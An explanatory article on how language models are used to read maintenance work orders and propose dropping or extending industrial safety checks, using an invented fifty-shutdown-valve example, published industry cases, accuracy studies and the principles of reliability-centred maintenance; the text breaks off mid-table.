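# When Language Models Recommend Removing Safety Checks from Maintenance Regimes

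## What happens when a language model proposes dropping an inspection?

A maintenance regime is the set of rules an industrial site uses to decide what to inspect, test, service and replace, and how often. These rules create a lot of work on offshore platforms and in refineries, and engineering firms have long sold reviews to find jobs a site could do less often or stop doing. In the past few years, some of these firms have started using large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to read the records these reviews rely on.

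Some of the jobs under review are safety checks. A check with no recorded finding in ten years may be unnecessary, or it may have prevented failures or found faults that nobody recorded as faults. These cases can look much the same in the records, so a model that reads only the records may be unable to tell them apart. Companies report large savings from AI-assisted reviews, but their public accounts do not show that anyone later looked for the failures that the reduced checks were meant to find.

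### Checks and the records they leave

JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, divides conventional maintenance into two strategies. Reactive maintenance, which many sites call corrective, means repairing equipment after it malfunctions. Preventive maintenance means inspecting, servicing or replacing equipment at fixed intervals, before anyone knows of a failure.

A check is preventive maintenance meant to find a fault or deterioration. An inspector measures the wall of a pipe to look for wear, which usually advances gradually and can be measured. Calibration compares an instrument with a reference and corrects its drift. Tests of standby equipment differ from both because a fire detector or an emergency generator does nothing visible until an emergency, so nobody notices if it breaks before then. Engineers call this a hidden failure, and they call a scheduled test that reveals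 it a failure-finding test.

Each job leaves a work order in the site's maintenance database, typically with a few coded fields (the equipment number, the date, the type of job, perhaps a failure code from a list) and a short note that the technician types. Reviewers most want to know the as-found condition, which is the item's state when the technician reached it, before any cleaning or adjustment. Often the note is the only place to record this, and notes can have very little detail. MRC's *The Maintenance Paradigm*, which offers advice for maintenance managers, warns against work orders that give "it's broken" as the reason and "it's fixed" as the repair.

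### Why companies want fewer checks

Money is the plainest reason to drop an inspection. Bain's *Reimagining Maintenance from Cost Center to Competitive Advantage* reports that maintenance typically makes up 18–23% of conversion cost (the cost of turning raw materials into products) in the chemical sector, but only 10–12% at the best companies. Offshore Engineer's *LR: Up to 40% of FPSO Maintenance Work 'Unnecessary'* cites an estimate by the consultancy Lloyd's Register that operators could save almost £600,000 a year per floating production vessel. Both figures come from firms that sell advice on the subject, but the irritation with unnecessary checks is real. JPT describes crews taking production offline for a check and finding everything in order.

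There is also a technical argument for doing less maintenance. Many kinds of equipment fail more often when new and again when old, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. An overhaul can return a machine to the start of the curve, where failures are more common. In *From complexity to clarity*, Kevin Stewart concludes that maintaining equipment too aggressively can cause failures. Stewart is an operations director at Wood, a British engineering company that sells an AI tool for maintenance reviews. His argument is sound for intrusive work on machines with this failure pattern, but weaker for a test that opens nothing up and replaces nothing.

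The rule reviewers use to choose which tasks to drop matters more than their motive. Alvarez & Marsal's *Offshore Maintenance in the UK North Sea* (2026) recommends that ageing platforms reduce preventive tasks "where failure modes are not observed", provided that safety and statutory requirements stay intact. A failure mode is a specific way in which an item fails, such as a valve sticking open. MRC offers a cruder yardstick, that about a quarter of a site's repair backlog should originate in preventive work. If it does not, managers should ask whether the preventive work is preventing anything. That is a reasonable first question for pumps and conveyors, but a failure-finding test may generate hardly any repair orders and still be the only way to learn that a safety device has failed.

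### What a language model adds

Before language models, a reviewer could count the coded fields, search the notes for words, or read the notes. Coded fields help only if they record what the reviewer needs, and the failure reports at Equinor, the Norwegian oil and gas company, had no structured field for the part that had failed. In *AI in maintenance management in Equinor*, Landstad and Knutsen compare a word search, which returned "unspecified" for one report, with a language model that picks the failed part from a predefined list. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the word search covered only the short text and the model also had the long one. Even so, it illustrates how a model can turn a technician's free description into something an analyst can count.

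*Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (2025) describes language models that do more than label log entries. They also identify what many entries have in common and generate hypotheses about reliability. A hypothesis such as "this task never finds anything" can easily lead to a recommendation to drop the task.

Stewart reports in *How to take your reliability centered maintenance strategy to the next level* that Wood's engineers can analyse corrective breakdowns over 90% quicker with the company's tool, maintAI, than with traditional methods. He writes that Wood delivers revised strategies for large portfolios of equipment in 6 to 12 weeks, down from 12 to 24 months. Reliability-centred maintenance justifies each task by the failure mode it addresses and the consequences of that failure. The language model contributes to one part of this method, the failure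 modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which is a table of an item's failure modes, their causes, their effects and the controls against them.

The data in Stewart's account come mostly from corrective breakdowns, which are failures that somebody noticed and repaired. He also mentions other neglected text, including operators' rounds and safety observations. But a review based on breakdowns will reveal little about equipment whose failures don't cause one.

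### An invented example: fifty shutdown valves

A hypothetical plant has fifty shutdown valves, which stay open in normal operation and must close to cut off the gas when something goes wrong. A valve that is stuck open looks the same as a healthy one, so every three months a technician commands each valve to close and checks whether it does.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Valves | 50 |
| Current test interval | 3 months |
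| Length of the record | 10 years |
| Operating experience | 500 valve-years |
| Tests in the record | 2,000 |
| Work orders with a failure code | 0 |
| Notes of a stuck valve that the technician freed and that then passed | 6 |
| Interval the model proposes | 12 months |

The company asks a language model which checks it could do less often. The model finds 2,000 valve tests with no coded failure and proposes testing annually, which would cut the plant's valve tests from 200 a year to 50. Doing a check less often is called an interval extension, and dropping it altogether is the extreme case.

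In each of the six notes, the technician found the valve stuck, worked it loose, repeated the test, saw it pass and closed the job as a completed test. Nobody did anything improper, and no repair order followed, so MRC's measure would not count these episodes either. But if the gas had needed shutting off that morning before the technician arrived, the valve would have stayed open. The record contains no failures unless the six notes count, in which case the rate is 6 ÷ 500 = 0.012 failures per valve-year, or about one for every 83 years of a single valve's service.

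This also shows why a company would want a language model. An engineer who spot-checks 100 of the 2,000 notes has about a one-in-four chance of finding any of the six. A model can go through every note, and if it reads them correctly and is instructed to look for as-found condition, it could flag all six for the engineer. If the same model were asked to summarise failure codes instead, it would confidently report zero failures.

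### The cuts that companies report

Wood has published the most. Its *maintAI* reports more than 50 projects and over a million maintenance hours "released". In one project, for a large North Sea operator, the company removed 46,000 hours of preventive maintenance a year across five sites and cancelled more than 65,000 hours of overdue work that it judged to add no value. Neither figure comes with a list of tasks, so an outsider cannot tell whether the hours were for lubrication rounds or valve tests.

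*Smart Maintenance*, a conference paper by Wood's staff (Stewart, Buchan, Salvan and colleagues, 2025), reports a larger figure, a reduction of 100,000 maintenance hours a year for one large oil and gas operator. The publisher's contents list for the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *SPE Offshore Europe Conference and Exhibition 2025* (2025) includes the paper among the talks on AI-supported operations in Aberdeen that September. The method sorts past maintenance actions into corrective, preventive and life-resetting (work after which an item counts as new). Language models then identify failure modes in the reports and logs, which cuts analysis time by over 95%, according to the abstract. Other AI steps assign equipment types and move records logged against a whole system to the right item.

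In the hypothetical plant, the analysis depends on that first sorting. The six jobs are classed as preventive because each was a scheduled test, so an analyst who looks for failures only among corrective jobs will miss all six.

A Lloyd's Register review, whose description mentions no language model, shows how large such reductions can be. It covered seven mature North Sea oil and gas sites where planned maintenance took 390,000 hours a year, the work of 180 full-time staff. (At that ratio, the 100,000 hours in the Wood paper equal about 46 full-time jobs.) The review cut the total to 245,000 hours and saved nearly £15 million. Lloyd's Register gives the reduction as 27%, but a fall from 390,000 to 245,000 is 37%, and the company does not explain the difference.

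This review covered nine areas, including valves, pumps, cranes, and fire and gas detection. So protective equipment is considered for maintenance cuts in practice, despite the general advice to leave safety requirements alone. Lloyd's Register writes that the customer achieved the result "without compromising safety", but it gives no measurement of detector performance before or after, and does not break down the 145,000 hours by area.

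An earlier Lloyd's Register project was explained more fully. JPT's *Aker BP Uses Data Intelligently To Cut Planned Maintenance in Half* describes a pilot on a floating production vessel in the Norwegian Sea, which covered 60 months of records for more than 1,700 fire and gas detectors. The engineers set test intervals to meet the minimum reliability that the operator's own safety specification required, which was 99.9% for smoke detectors and 99.3% for the other types. Readers can dispute these targets or check performance against them, whereas the description "low-value task" gives them nothing to check.

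### What a follow-up would have to measure

Unlike most of this literature, *Smart Maintenance* includes a follow-up. After a first project in 2022, the authors collected performance data on a cluster of UK offshore sites from the maintenance database. They used AI to assess the cluster's reliability and performance and to validate their method. The abstract does not specify the measures used or mention test results or hidden failures.

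Stewart describes what may be the same project, though he does not identify it. Wood analysed four years of data and reduced maintenance effort by 15%. Stewart reports "no drop in performance" three years later and a saving of £1.5 million a year. This is useful evidence for equipment that runs all the time, because if the company had cut pump maintenance too far, breakdowns would probably have begun within three years, and the database would contain them.

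Standby equipment can fail without anyone noticing. A shutdown valve that sticks open causes no downtime and prompts no repair order. The failure enters the database only if a technician tests the valve and records its condition before freeing it, or if the valve fails to close in an emergency. A follow-up could therefore detect hidden failures if the sites kept testing their protective equipment, recorded the as-found condition, and counted those results separately from general reliability. Nothing in the published description indicates that Wood did this, so "no drop in performance" does not show that the safety devices still work. Alvarez & Marsal proposes to confirm cuts by watching trends in corrective work and availability, which would also miss these failures.

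Small numbers make the problem worse, because at 0.012 failures per valve-year, the fifty invented valves would produce only about two stuck valves in three years. An analyst could easily treat two as effectively none, or blame bad luck. If the failure rate stayed the same, the count would be about two whether the valves were tested quarterly or annually, but with annual tests a valve could stay stuck for longer before anyone found out.

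Stewart also argues for longer intervals by comparing clients. A mining company and an oil and gas company do the same task every 12 months, and their mean times to failure are 4.1 and 3.5 years respectively. A refinery does it every 24 months, and its mean time to failure is 3.6 years and improving. He concludes that the first two could reduce their maintenance and remain confident about uptime. Three clients in three industries are weak evidence for that, because their equipment may work under quite different loads and the refinery's mean time to failure is lower than the mining company's. This argument, too, judges maintenance by uptime.

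### How far the public evidence goes

Buchan's *Enhancing maintenance efficiency in energy assets through AI* comes closest to describing a model that proposes cuts. He writes that Wood's method uses AI to "sift through and eliminate non-value-adding tasks", and his keywords include GPT and large language models. But in his detailed account, generative AI classifies failure modes, reliability modelling supplies the analysis of the equipment, and experts review the recommendations before they enter the maintenance system.

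Woodside, an Australian energy company, describes a similar division of labour for its tool Maint Intel. According to Woodside's *Right fix at right time*, AI analysed the maintenance records, identified failure modes and fed the results into statistical models, which recommended the intervals. It does not say whether the AI was a language model. Woodside's *Artificial Intelligence* says the tool could cut maintenance hours on the company's Angel platform by 15%. Offshore, a trade magazine, reported plans to extend the tool to other facilities during 2026. In December, iTnews' *Woodside Energy reveals financial ROI for its AI-optimised maintenance* put the return in the tens of millions over the life of the assets.

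The public cases document AI-assisted cuts, and in Wood's case language models read the text the cuts were based on. None documents a language model that assessed the evidence on a safety check by itself and recommended dropping the check. For the fifty valves, this distinction may matter less than it seems. If a language model labels the six notes "routine test, passed", the statistical model that uses those labels receives a failure count of zero, and its recommendation will be wrong even if its mathematics is sound.

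Other projects do not propose cuts, and some have different aims. Equinor wants better failure data partly to optimise its preventive programme, but Landstad and Knutsen demonstrate only the classification. Dissanayake, Carydias and Stewart (2025), in *Revolutionising assurance oversight with AI*, apply Wood's methods directly to safety-critical equipment, the barriers against major accidents. To strengthen oversight, the AI links each performance requirement to the maintenance tasks meant to verify it, with up to 80% accuracy. Harbola (2025), in *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)*, uses a model to turn vibration readings and manuals into repair advice and inspection checklists, which is more likely to add checks than remove them. In the American nuclear industry, Khojandi, Coble and colleagues, in *O&Mgpt*, propose a tool that ranks work orders by priority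 and explains its ranking to the plant's experts. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) uses language-model agents to group repair jobs on industrial chillers and predict the next ones.

None of these accounts traces an accident, or even a failed safety device, to a cut that a language model proposed. This is weak evidence that the cuts are safe, because they are recent, the companies that describe them also sell or use the tools, and a disabled valve can go unnoticed for years until an emergency. The nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, is the 2005 disaster at the Texas City refinery. Lloyd's Register's *Reducing the maintenance burden across oil and gas operations* (2019) says that the US Chemical Safety Board linked the disaster to spending decisions in the 1990s, when low oil prices led the company to cut maintenance,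 training and operators' jobs. The board's finding does not separate the effect of the maintenance cuts from that of the other two. But years passed between those decisions and the accident, so a three-year follow-up begun after the cuts could have ended well before it.

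## How does a model get from work orders to a recommendation, and how well does it read them?

A proposal to test the fifty valves once a year is the result of a calculation. Software cleans the text of the work orders and assigns each order to a piece of equipment. It separates failures from planned work, labels the failure mode, calculates a failure rate from the number of failures and the time in service, and converts that rate into a test interval. Language models do most of the reading, and ordinary code or a statistical model usually does the arithmetic. Missing a failure makes the equipment look more reliable and lengthens the interval, while inventing a failure or counting one twice shortens the interval and leads the company to run some unneeded tests.

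The most detailed public account of how a model reads maintenance records comes from wind power. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, to label 16,316 real records from 31 wind farms for engineers to review. The run cost $369, about two cents a record, and the tasks took just under seven hours. The model did not produce a maintenance schedule, but any schedule built on such records would depend on the same labels.

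### Cleaning the text and finding the equipment

Software first gathers everything people wrote about a job, puts the notes in date order, strips out formatting debris and expands common abbreviations. Later notes matter because the first may record only that a machine stopped, while one written two days later may identify the broken part. Some text never reaches the software. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes exports from a rice-processing plant in which the short description holds about 40 characters. If a technician types the location first and "found stuck" last, the failure may be cut off.

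Removing near-duplicate logs before counting failures can make the failure rate look too low. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025) thinned out repetitive logs to get a varied test set of just over 400, which is sensible for testing labels. But if the same step came before a failure count, it could reduce six near-identical notes about stuck valves to one, and the estimated failure rate would fall by five sixths. The paper cites Hodkiewicz and Ho, who found that the choice of cleaning method can change a component's estimated life by a factor of three.

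Next, each record must be matched to the right piece of equipment. In the 2026 wind study, 1,251 records had no equipment code, and the workflow filled in only 496 of them, partly because these records often contained little text. *Automated Knowledge Extraction from Plant Records to Support Predictive Maintenance* (Mandelli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem at nuclear plants that keep written reports and sensor readings in separate databases, with little or no way to cross-reference them. Its remedy is a digital model of the plant's structure, to which software attaches each record.

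If a note about a stuck valve ends up under "gas system", the valve's record is missing a failure but still includes all its years in service, so its failure rate comes out too low.

### Failure or planned work?

For safety checks, the most consequential step is deciding which work orders describe failures. Malyi and colleagues started with orders that the operator had coded as corrective or predictive (work prompted by an expected failure). This is a reasonable way to collect turbine faults, but the same filter would remove all 2,000 valve tests before any orders reached a model, because the tests are preventive work.

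A failure that passed the filter could still be left out of the count if the model labelled the record preventive. The model changed the maintenance type of 24.5% of the wind records, often from corrective to preventive work, inspection or a simple reset. Ordinary code then barred any record labelled preventive from receiving a failure mode. The paper's first author checked a sample that included 174 records changed to another named type, and approved 64.9% of those changes.

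Raj tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which tended to take the code "Preventive" literally and class real wear failures as planned work. When Raj let the model override a set of hand-written rules, the data set lost 99 of its 357 failures. A failure rate based on the remainder would be about 28% too low. Raj then changed the policy so that the rules' classification is kept and a disagreement moves the record up the queue for human review.

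The same problem with safety equipment may also appear in the wind data. Malyi and colleagues read all 1,214 records that the workflow had labelled as having no applicable failure mode. Many were labelled correctly, since they described clean inspections, lubrication or upgrades, but others described leaks, corrosion and failed aviation lights, which warn aircraft of the turbines.

### What a short note leaves open

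Some of these errors are hard to blame on the model. The note "freed and retested OK" describes a valve that failed, then passed after a technician freed it. A model prompted to say whether the valve passed its test would be correct to answer yes. But only the valve's condition before the technician touched it matters for the test interval, and in that condition it would not have closed.

The meaning of "no fault found" depends on why the technician was there. After a scheduled test, it is evidence that the valve worked. After an operator has reported that the valve failed to close, it may mean that an intermittent fault had gone away by the time someone looked. The 2026 wind workflow produced the cautious category "without confirmed hardware defect" for a similar case, an overload alarm on the motor that turns the turbine into the wind. This category preserves the alarm without asserting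 a failure, but whoever counts the failures must still decide whether to include it.

"Checked, adjusted" doesn't record how far the item had drifted. A technician could write it about a gas detector that read slightly low and needed routine adjustment, or about one that had failed because it had drifted so far that it would never raise an alarm. A measurement taken before the adjustment would distinguish the two, but such measurements are often missing. In *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs*, the models that audited the logs found many references to temperature or pressure without a value or unit.

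Other notes have almost no content. In the 2026 study, 2,065 records (12.7%) had too little information for the workflow to determine the maintenance type, the action or the failure mode. None was blank, but many had additions such as "work completed" or "see details". The audit in the earlier study also found that technicians had left some observation fields empty or copied the description into them.

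A note copied from the previous visit is harder to spot because it looks complete. If the last visit was clean, the copy adds another clean test to the record, whatever the technician found this time and even if nobody did the test. Software can search for identical notes on the same valve, but technicians will also write identical notes about a healthy valve year after year, so a match is only a reason to ask whether the note was copied.

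It is safest to count an uninformative note as unknown. If 400 of the 2,000 valve notes were empty, the six failures would come from 1,600 informative tests, or 400 valve-years. Counting the empty notes as passes would give an estimated rate of 0.012 failures per valve-year. Excluding them would give 0.015, assuming that valves failed about as often in those tests as in the others.

### Naming the failure mode

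After the software identifies failures, it must classify them. Malyi and colleagues had the model list failure modes for each turbine system from batches of records, then choose from that list for each record separately. The assessor approved 87.7% of the specific names. Many of the rejected names included details that the record didn't support. In one case, the record supported a defective generator bearing, but the label also specified the kind of fatigue.

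The categories can distort a count. One of the model's failure-mode categories covered a brake that "fails to release or hold as intended", which combines two opposite failures. For a shutdown valve, the equivalent category would mix valves that stay open in an emergency with valves that close for no reason. The first failure leaves the gas flowing and the second stops production, so a single rate for both would be of little use in setting a test interval. Splitting one failure across several categories also distorts the count. If two of the six notes went under "sticking stem", two under "stiff actuator" and two under "slow to close", one problem would look like three very rare ones.

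Rare events can also get lost because their reports don't resemble any others. In *A systematic procedure for the analysis of maintenance reports*, Valcamonico, Baraldi and colleagues used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to group a few hundred reports on train traction systems. Their method leaves some reports ungrouped, and they treat these as possible rare events. An analyst who discarded them as noise would lose the records that most need an expert's attention.

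Uncertainty has a similar effect in the 2026 wind workflow, which accepted a label only if the model rated its confidence as high and did not flag the record for human review. Otherwise, it recorded "not enough information". About 21% of the records ended without a failure mode, some because of this rule and some for other reasons. The assessor approved only 46.7% of these unresolved outcomes in the sample, and often rejected the others because the text supported a broader label or showed that there was no failure. It is good practice not to guess a label, but if nobody follows up the unresolved records, possible failures are left out of the count just as non-failures are.

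### Counting, and turning the count into an interval

The basic calculation divides the number of failures by the time in service, but the number of failures can differ from the number of records. Malyi and colleagues had 101 work orders labelled "Replace gearbox", which looked high to the operator. When they read the orders, they found that 48 were the main account of a replacement and 34 were further or possibly duplicate accounts. Nine only planned or suggested a replacement, four covered administrative or related work, and six remained unclear. Counting every labelled order as a replacement would have roughly doubled the estimated replacement rate, an error that favours more maintenance.

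Language models are also poorly suited to counting. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis* used GPT-5 to sort 1,065 power converter logs into 15 failure modes and give a count for each, but it treats these counts as estimates. The 2026 workflow uses ordinary code for the counting.

The denominator, time in service, can also be wrong. If ten of the fifty valves had spent half the decade disconnected, the plant would have 450 valve-years of experience instead of 500, and the true rate would be higher than the calculated one.

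Finally, a reliability model compares the rate with some limit and works out the longest acceptable interval. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the plant will tolerate an average of three stuck valves in every ten rounds of tests, or 0.3 per round. The expected number per round is 50 valves × the failure rate × the interval in years. Changing only the number of failures that the software finds in the same 2,000 notes gives these results:

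| Failures counted | Estimated rate per valve-year | Longest interval within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (each counted twice) | 0.024 | 3 months |
| 6 | 0.012 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.006 | 12 months |
| 0 | 0 | No limit |

A model that misses half the failures calculates an interval twice as long as it would with the full count. With this limit, a model that overlooked three of the six notes would arrive at annual testing, and its arithmetic would look correct. A count of zero is worse, because any interval then satisfies this simple formula.

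### How the studies scored the reading

The published evaluations measure different things, and their scores depend heavily on where the correct answers came from. In the 2025 benchmark, Malyi and colleagues treated GPT-5's labels as correct and measured how closely ten other models matched them. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the model flagged). OpenAI's o3 came closest, scoring 0.89 on the category of the problem but only 0.77 on the maintenance type, the label that separates repairs from planned work.

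These scores measure agreement with GPT-5, which may have been wrong. GPT-5 matched the most common label among all the models 80% of the time, the second-lowest rate of any model. The benchmark also used the more informative logs, so the models would probably score lower on everyday records.

The models' self-reported confidence also varied in reliability. High-confidence labels scored 0.91 for o3 and 0.64 for Microsoft's Phi-4. A rule that accepts every high-confidence label would therefore work much better with o3 than with Phi-4.

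*Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis* used models to generate hypotheses from 10,926 real logs, with no reference answers to score them against. One hypothesis was about a wind farm where many fire detectors and their bases had been replaced. It proposed that the detectors might be too sensitive to dust or humidity, which would lead to false alarms and precautionary replacements. It is also plausible that the detectors had stopped working. The two explanations have opposite implications for how often to test the detectors, and the study did not check which was right.

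In the 2026 study, one reviewer checked the model's labels for 800 records against the original text. The reviewer approved 77.5% of the failure-mode outcomes, including decisions not to name a failure mode, and approved all four labels for 58.8% of the records. A second expert might have judged differently. Malyi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Walgern and others in which two organisations classified the same turbine reports. For some subsystems, one organisation's classifications gave a failure rate 3.5 times the other's.

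Raj avoided this difficulty by using a program to generate 400 synthetic work orders, with messy abbreviations and misleading codes, and keeping the correct answers in a separate file. The language model alone got the failure mode right 55.4% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the hand-written rules. The comparison favours the rules because Raj wrote their vocabulary alongside the generator's. It also tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting. The results are therefore better evidence of the kind of mistake a model can make than of how often current models make it.

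Two other studies address this question less directly. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* tested CodeReAct, an IBM system in which a language model writes and runs code to answer questions about real chiller records. On the first pass, two older models completed 72% and 56% of 36 requests. A reviewing model judged each result, and the researchers then checked the successes. Many failures were programming errors. The paper doesn't report how accurately a model had assigned failure codes to the work orders.

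In *Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs*, Kumar, Farahat and Gupta of Hitachi asked models to predict what an aircraft mechanic did about a reported problem. They used real logs from the University of North Dakota and compared each prediction with the mechanic's entry. They left out 736 problems for which the log contained between 2 and 19 different actions, so the test excluded many of the cases where the right action was least obvious. The scores measured similarity of wording or meaning, which is a weak test of correctness. For example, "valve closed on test" and "valve not closed on test" differ by one word but report opposite results.

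| Study | Records | Source of the correct answers | Main result | Safety equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malyi and colleagues, 2025 benchmark | Just over 400 real turbine logs | GPT-5 | Best F1: 0.89 for problem category, 0.77 for maintenance type | No separate score |
| *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* | 10,926 real turbine logs | None | Unscored hypotheses | Fire detectors in one hypothesis |
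| Malyi and colleagues, 2026 framework | 16,316 real turbine records, 800 checked | The first author | 77.5% of failure-mode outcomes approved | Present, no separate score |
| Raj | 400 synthetic work orders | The program that generated them | Failure mode: 55.4% for the model, 88.9% for rules | None described |
| *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* | 4,392 real chiller work orders | A reviewing model, then the researchers | 72% and 56% of requests completed | No separate score |
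| Kumar and colleagues | 2,859 real aviation log entries | The mechanics' own entries | Similarity of text only | No separate score |

Newer models would probably beat most of these figures. They would still have no way to recover an as-found condition that nobody typed.

### Right on 1,994 records out of 2,000

Overall accuracy is a particularly bad measure when failures are rare. A model that labeled all 2,000 valve tests "passed, no failure" would be correct on 1,994 of them, for an accuracy of 99.7%, but it would miss all six failures, so its recall would be zero.

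Suppose another model flags five of the six failures but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean notes, or about 100. Its accuracy is only 95%, and its precision is about 5%, since 100 of the 105 flagged notes are false alarms. It is still far more useful, because an engineer could read 105 short notes in a morning, confirm the five failures and estimate a rate of 0.010 per valve-year, close to the true 0.012.

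Good precision and recall on one set of records may not carry over to another. Raj's rules separated failures from planned work with 98.9% precision and 97.2% recall, but nearly nine in ten of the synthetic orders were failures. That works out to about 4 of the 43 planned jobs being wrongly flagged as failures. At the same error rates, the rules would raise around 185 false alarms on the 2,000 valve tests, alongside the six real failures, and precision would fall to about 3%. Four errors are too few for a firm estimate, but precision would fall steeply at any similar error rate.

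An early study shows another way an average can hide rare failures. In 2023, Stewart, Hodkiewicz and Li trained GPT-3.5 on expert labels and tested it on 62 observations. According to Malyi and colleagues, training raised its F1 score from 0.46 to 0.81 when every label decision counted equally. When every failure mode counted equally, however rare, the trained model scored only 0.62, which suggests that it did worse on the rarer modes.

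Checking a random sample has a similar weakness. The 800 records the first author assessed were 4.9% of the wind archive. The same share of the valve tests would be 98 notes. Like the engineer's spot check of 100, that sample would probably include none of the six failures. The check could then find no errors even if the model had missed all six, giving a recall of zero.

### Whether anyone tested the interval

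None of these studies tests whether a proposed interval is sound. Malyi and colleagues only assign labels, and say that a reliability analysis would still need a clear definition of a failure event and a record of time in service. Raj leaves interval suggestions to future work. Synthetic data would work well for testing intervals, because whoever writes the generator knows the true failure rate and could check the software's interval against it.

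CodeReAct comes closest to scheduling. It looked for repeating intervals between jobs of the same kind in two chillers' histories and found no obvious pattern. A statistical model that predicted the type of each chiller's next work order from the current one was right 29.4% of the time for one chiller and 65.4% for the other. But the most common type made up 30.4% of the first chiller's orders and 68.3% of the second's, so always predicting that type would probably have done about as well. Even a perfect score would only have shown that the model could predict the site's maintenance, which may have been too much or too little.

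## What does reliability-centred maintenance require before a check is dropped?

Reliability-centred maintenance (RCM) is a method for deciding whether a site does too much maintenance or too little. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers developed it in the 1960s and 1970s and used it to eliminate a great deal of work, so a proposal to remove a check is consistent with the method. But an RCM analyst must justify each cut in terms of how the equipment fails and what happens when it does.

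### How the airlines learned to do less

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) for Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (US Department of the Army, 2003) begins its history in the late 1950s, when maintenance costs had become intolerable for the airlines. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had meanwhile learned that airlines could not control the failure rate of certain engines by changing the frequency or content of overhauls. In 1960 the industry formed a task force to study what scheduled maintenance achieved. The question became urgent with the Boeing 747, which was so large and complex that traditional maintenance threatened to make it unprofitable.

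Two United Airlines engineers, Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap, set out the full method in a 1978 report for the US Department of Defense. WBDG, an online guide for building engineers, quotes their central finding that a policy relying only on a maximum operating age would "have little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever age the airline chose.

Scheduled maintenance fell sharply under RCM. The traditional programme for the DC-8 airliner required scheduled overhauls of 339 items, while the RCM programme for the later DC-10 required seven. The Department of the Army also compares 4 million hours of structural inspections for the DC-8 with 66,000 for the 747. Better design of the later aircraft may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to account for the whole drop from 339 overhaul items to seven. Airlines still adjust their programmes on similar principles, and the FAA's *Reliability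 Program Methods* (2018, last updated July 2026) covers changes to tasks and intervals.

Behind the finding were studies of how an item's chance of failure changes with age, given that it has survived so far. WBDG gives the share of items that followed each of six patterns in three studies:

| Chance of failure as the item ages | United Airlines, 1968 | Bromberg (Sweden), 1973 | US Navy, 1983 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
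| High, then flat, then rising (the bathtub curve) | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Flat, then rising | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Rising steadily | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Low when new, then quickly up to a flat level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Flat throughout | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| High when new, then flat | 68% | 66% | 29% |

Setting a replacement age can help when the failure rate rises late in life, a pattern that covers 8–23% of the items. The bathtub curve, which Stewart used to argue that aggressive maintenance causes failures, is rare. His conclusion is stronger for the most common airline pattern, though, because items that follow it have no wear-out for an overhaul to prevent. The Navy's figures differ considerably from the airline's, and Moubray cautions in *Introduction to Reliability-centered Maintenance* that industrial equipment need not match the aircraft percentages.

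A machine full of parts that wear can still have a flat failure curve. EPRI's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), written for nuclear plants by the US electricity industry's research institute, attributes this to complexity. A compressor may have a hundred ways to fail, each with its own timetable, and together they produce a roughly constant failure rate. Maintenance flattens the curve further by catching much of the wear and leaving the machine with parts of many different ages. So the curve for well-maintained equipment might not stay flat if maintenance stopped.

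Nowlan and Heap's finding concerns overhauls and replacements at a fixed age, so it does not by itself support dropping a check. For turbine engines, the airlines replaced the scheduled overhaul with maintenance based on the engine's condition, which halved shop costs compared with the DC-8. They could go longer without overhauling an engine because they kept checking its condition.

### From function to consequence

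Moubray, who wrote a widely used textbook on RCM, breaks the analysis into seven questions. The first is what the users need the equipment to do, and answering it usually takes about a third of the effort. For the fifty shutdown valves, the function might be to close within 30 seconds of a command and stop the gas. A functional failure is any state in which the valve can't do that, such as staying open, taking 45 seconds to close, or leaking once closed.

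A list of work orders won't supply this definition. EPRI notes that work orders almost never identify functional failures directly, and that an engineer usually has to decide which ones record a failure. Similarly, a language model given the entry "closed in 45 s" can't identify it as a valve failure unless someone also provides the 30-second limit.

The analysis then identifies the failure modes that could put the valve in each failed state, such as sticking open. Safety analysts use "failure mode" for the state of the equipment ("fails to close"), while maintenance staff often mean the cause ("stem binding from corrosion"). A proposal should give both, because the state determines how dangerous the failure is and the cause determines which task could catch it.

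The list has to include failures that have happened on this or similar equipment. Moubray also includes failures that existing maintenance prevents, and failures that have never happened but are a real possibility. A model that builds its list from breakdown reports will mostly find failures that have happened. It will miss most of the failures that current maintenance prevents, which are the ones most likely to occur if maintenance is cut.

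The analyst then describes the effect of each failure mode, including whether anyone would notice it, and classifies the consequence. Naval Air Systems Command's *The Naval Aviation Reliability-Centered Maintenance Process* (2016), the manual for US Navy aircraft, does this with a few questions. The analyst first asks whether the operating crew would notice the failure during normal duties. If they would have to take off a panel to see it, the failure is hidden. The analyst then asks whether the failure could kill or severely injure someone, or break an environmental rule. For a hidden failure, the question is whether it could do so when combined with a second failure or an emergency.

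Failures found to have no safety or environmental consequences have only operational or economic ones, such as lost production and repair bills. A stuck shutdown valve does not belong in this group because it is a hidden failure with safety consequences.

### The tests a task has to pass

Only now does the analyst consider what to do about the failure. A task is applicable if it suits the way the item fails. The conditions depend on the kind of task:

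| Task | Applicable if | What sets the interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection for deterioration | There is a detectable warning sign, and the time from the sign to failure is fairly consistent and long enough to act in | The time from warning sign to failure |
| Overhaul or replacement at a fixed age | The item has an identifiable wear-out age, enough items survive to reach it, and the work restores their resistance to failure | The wear-out age |
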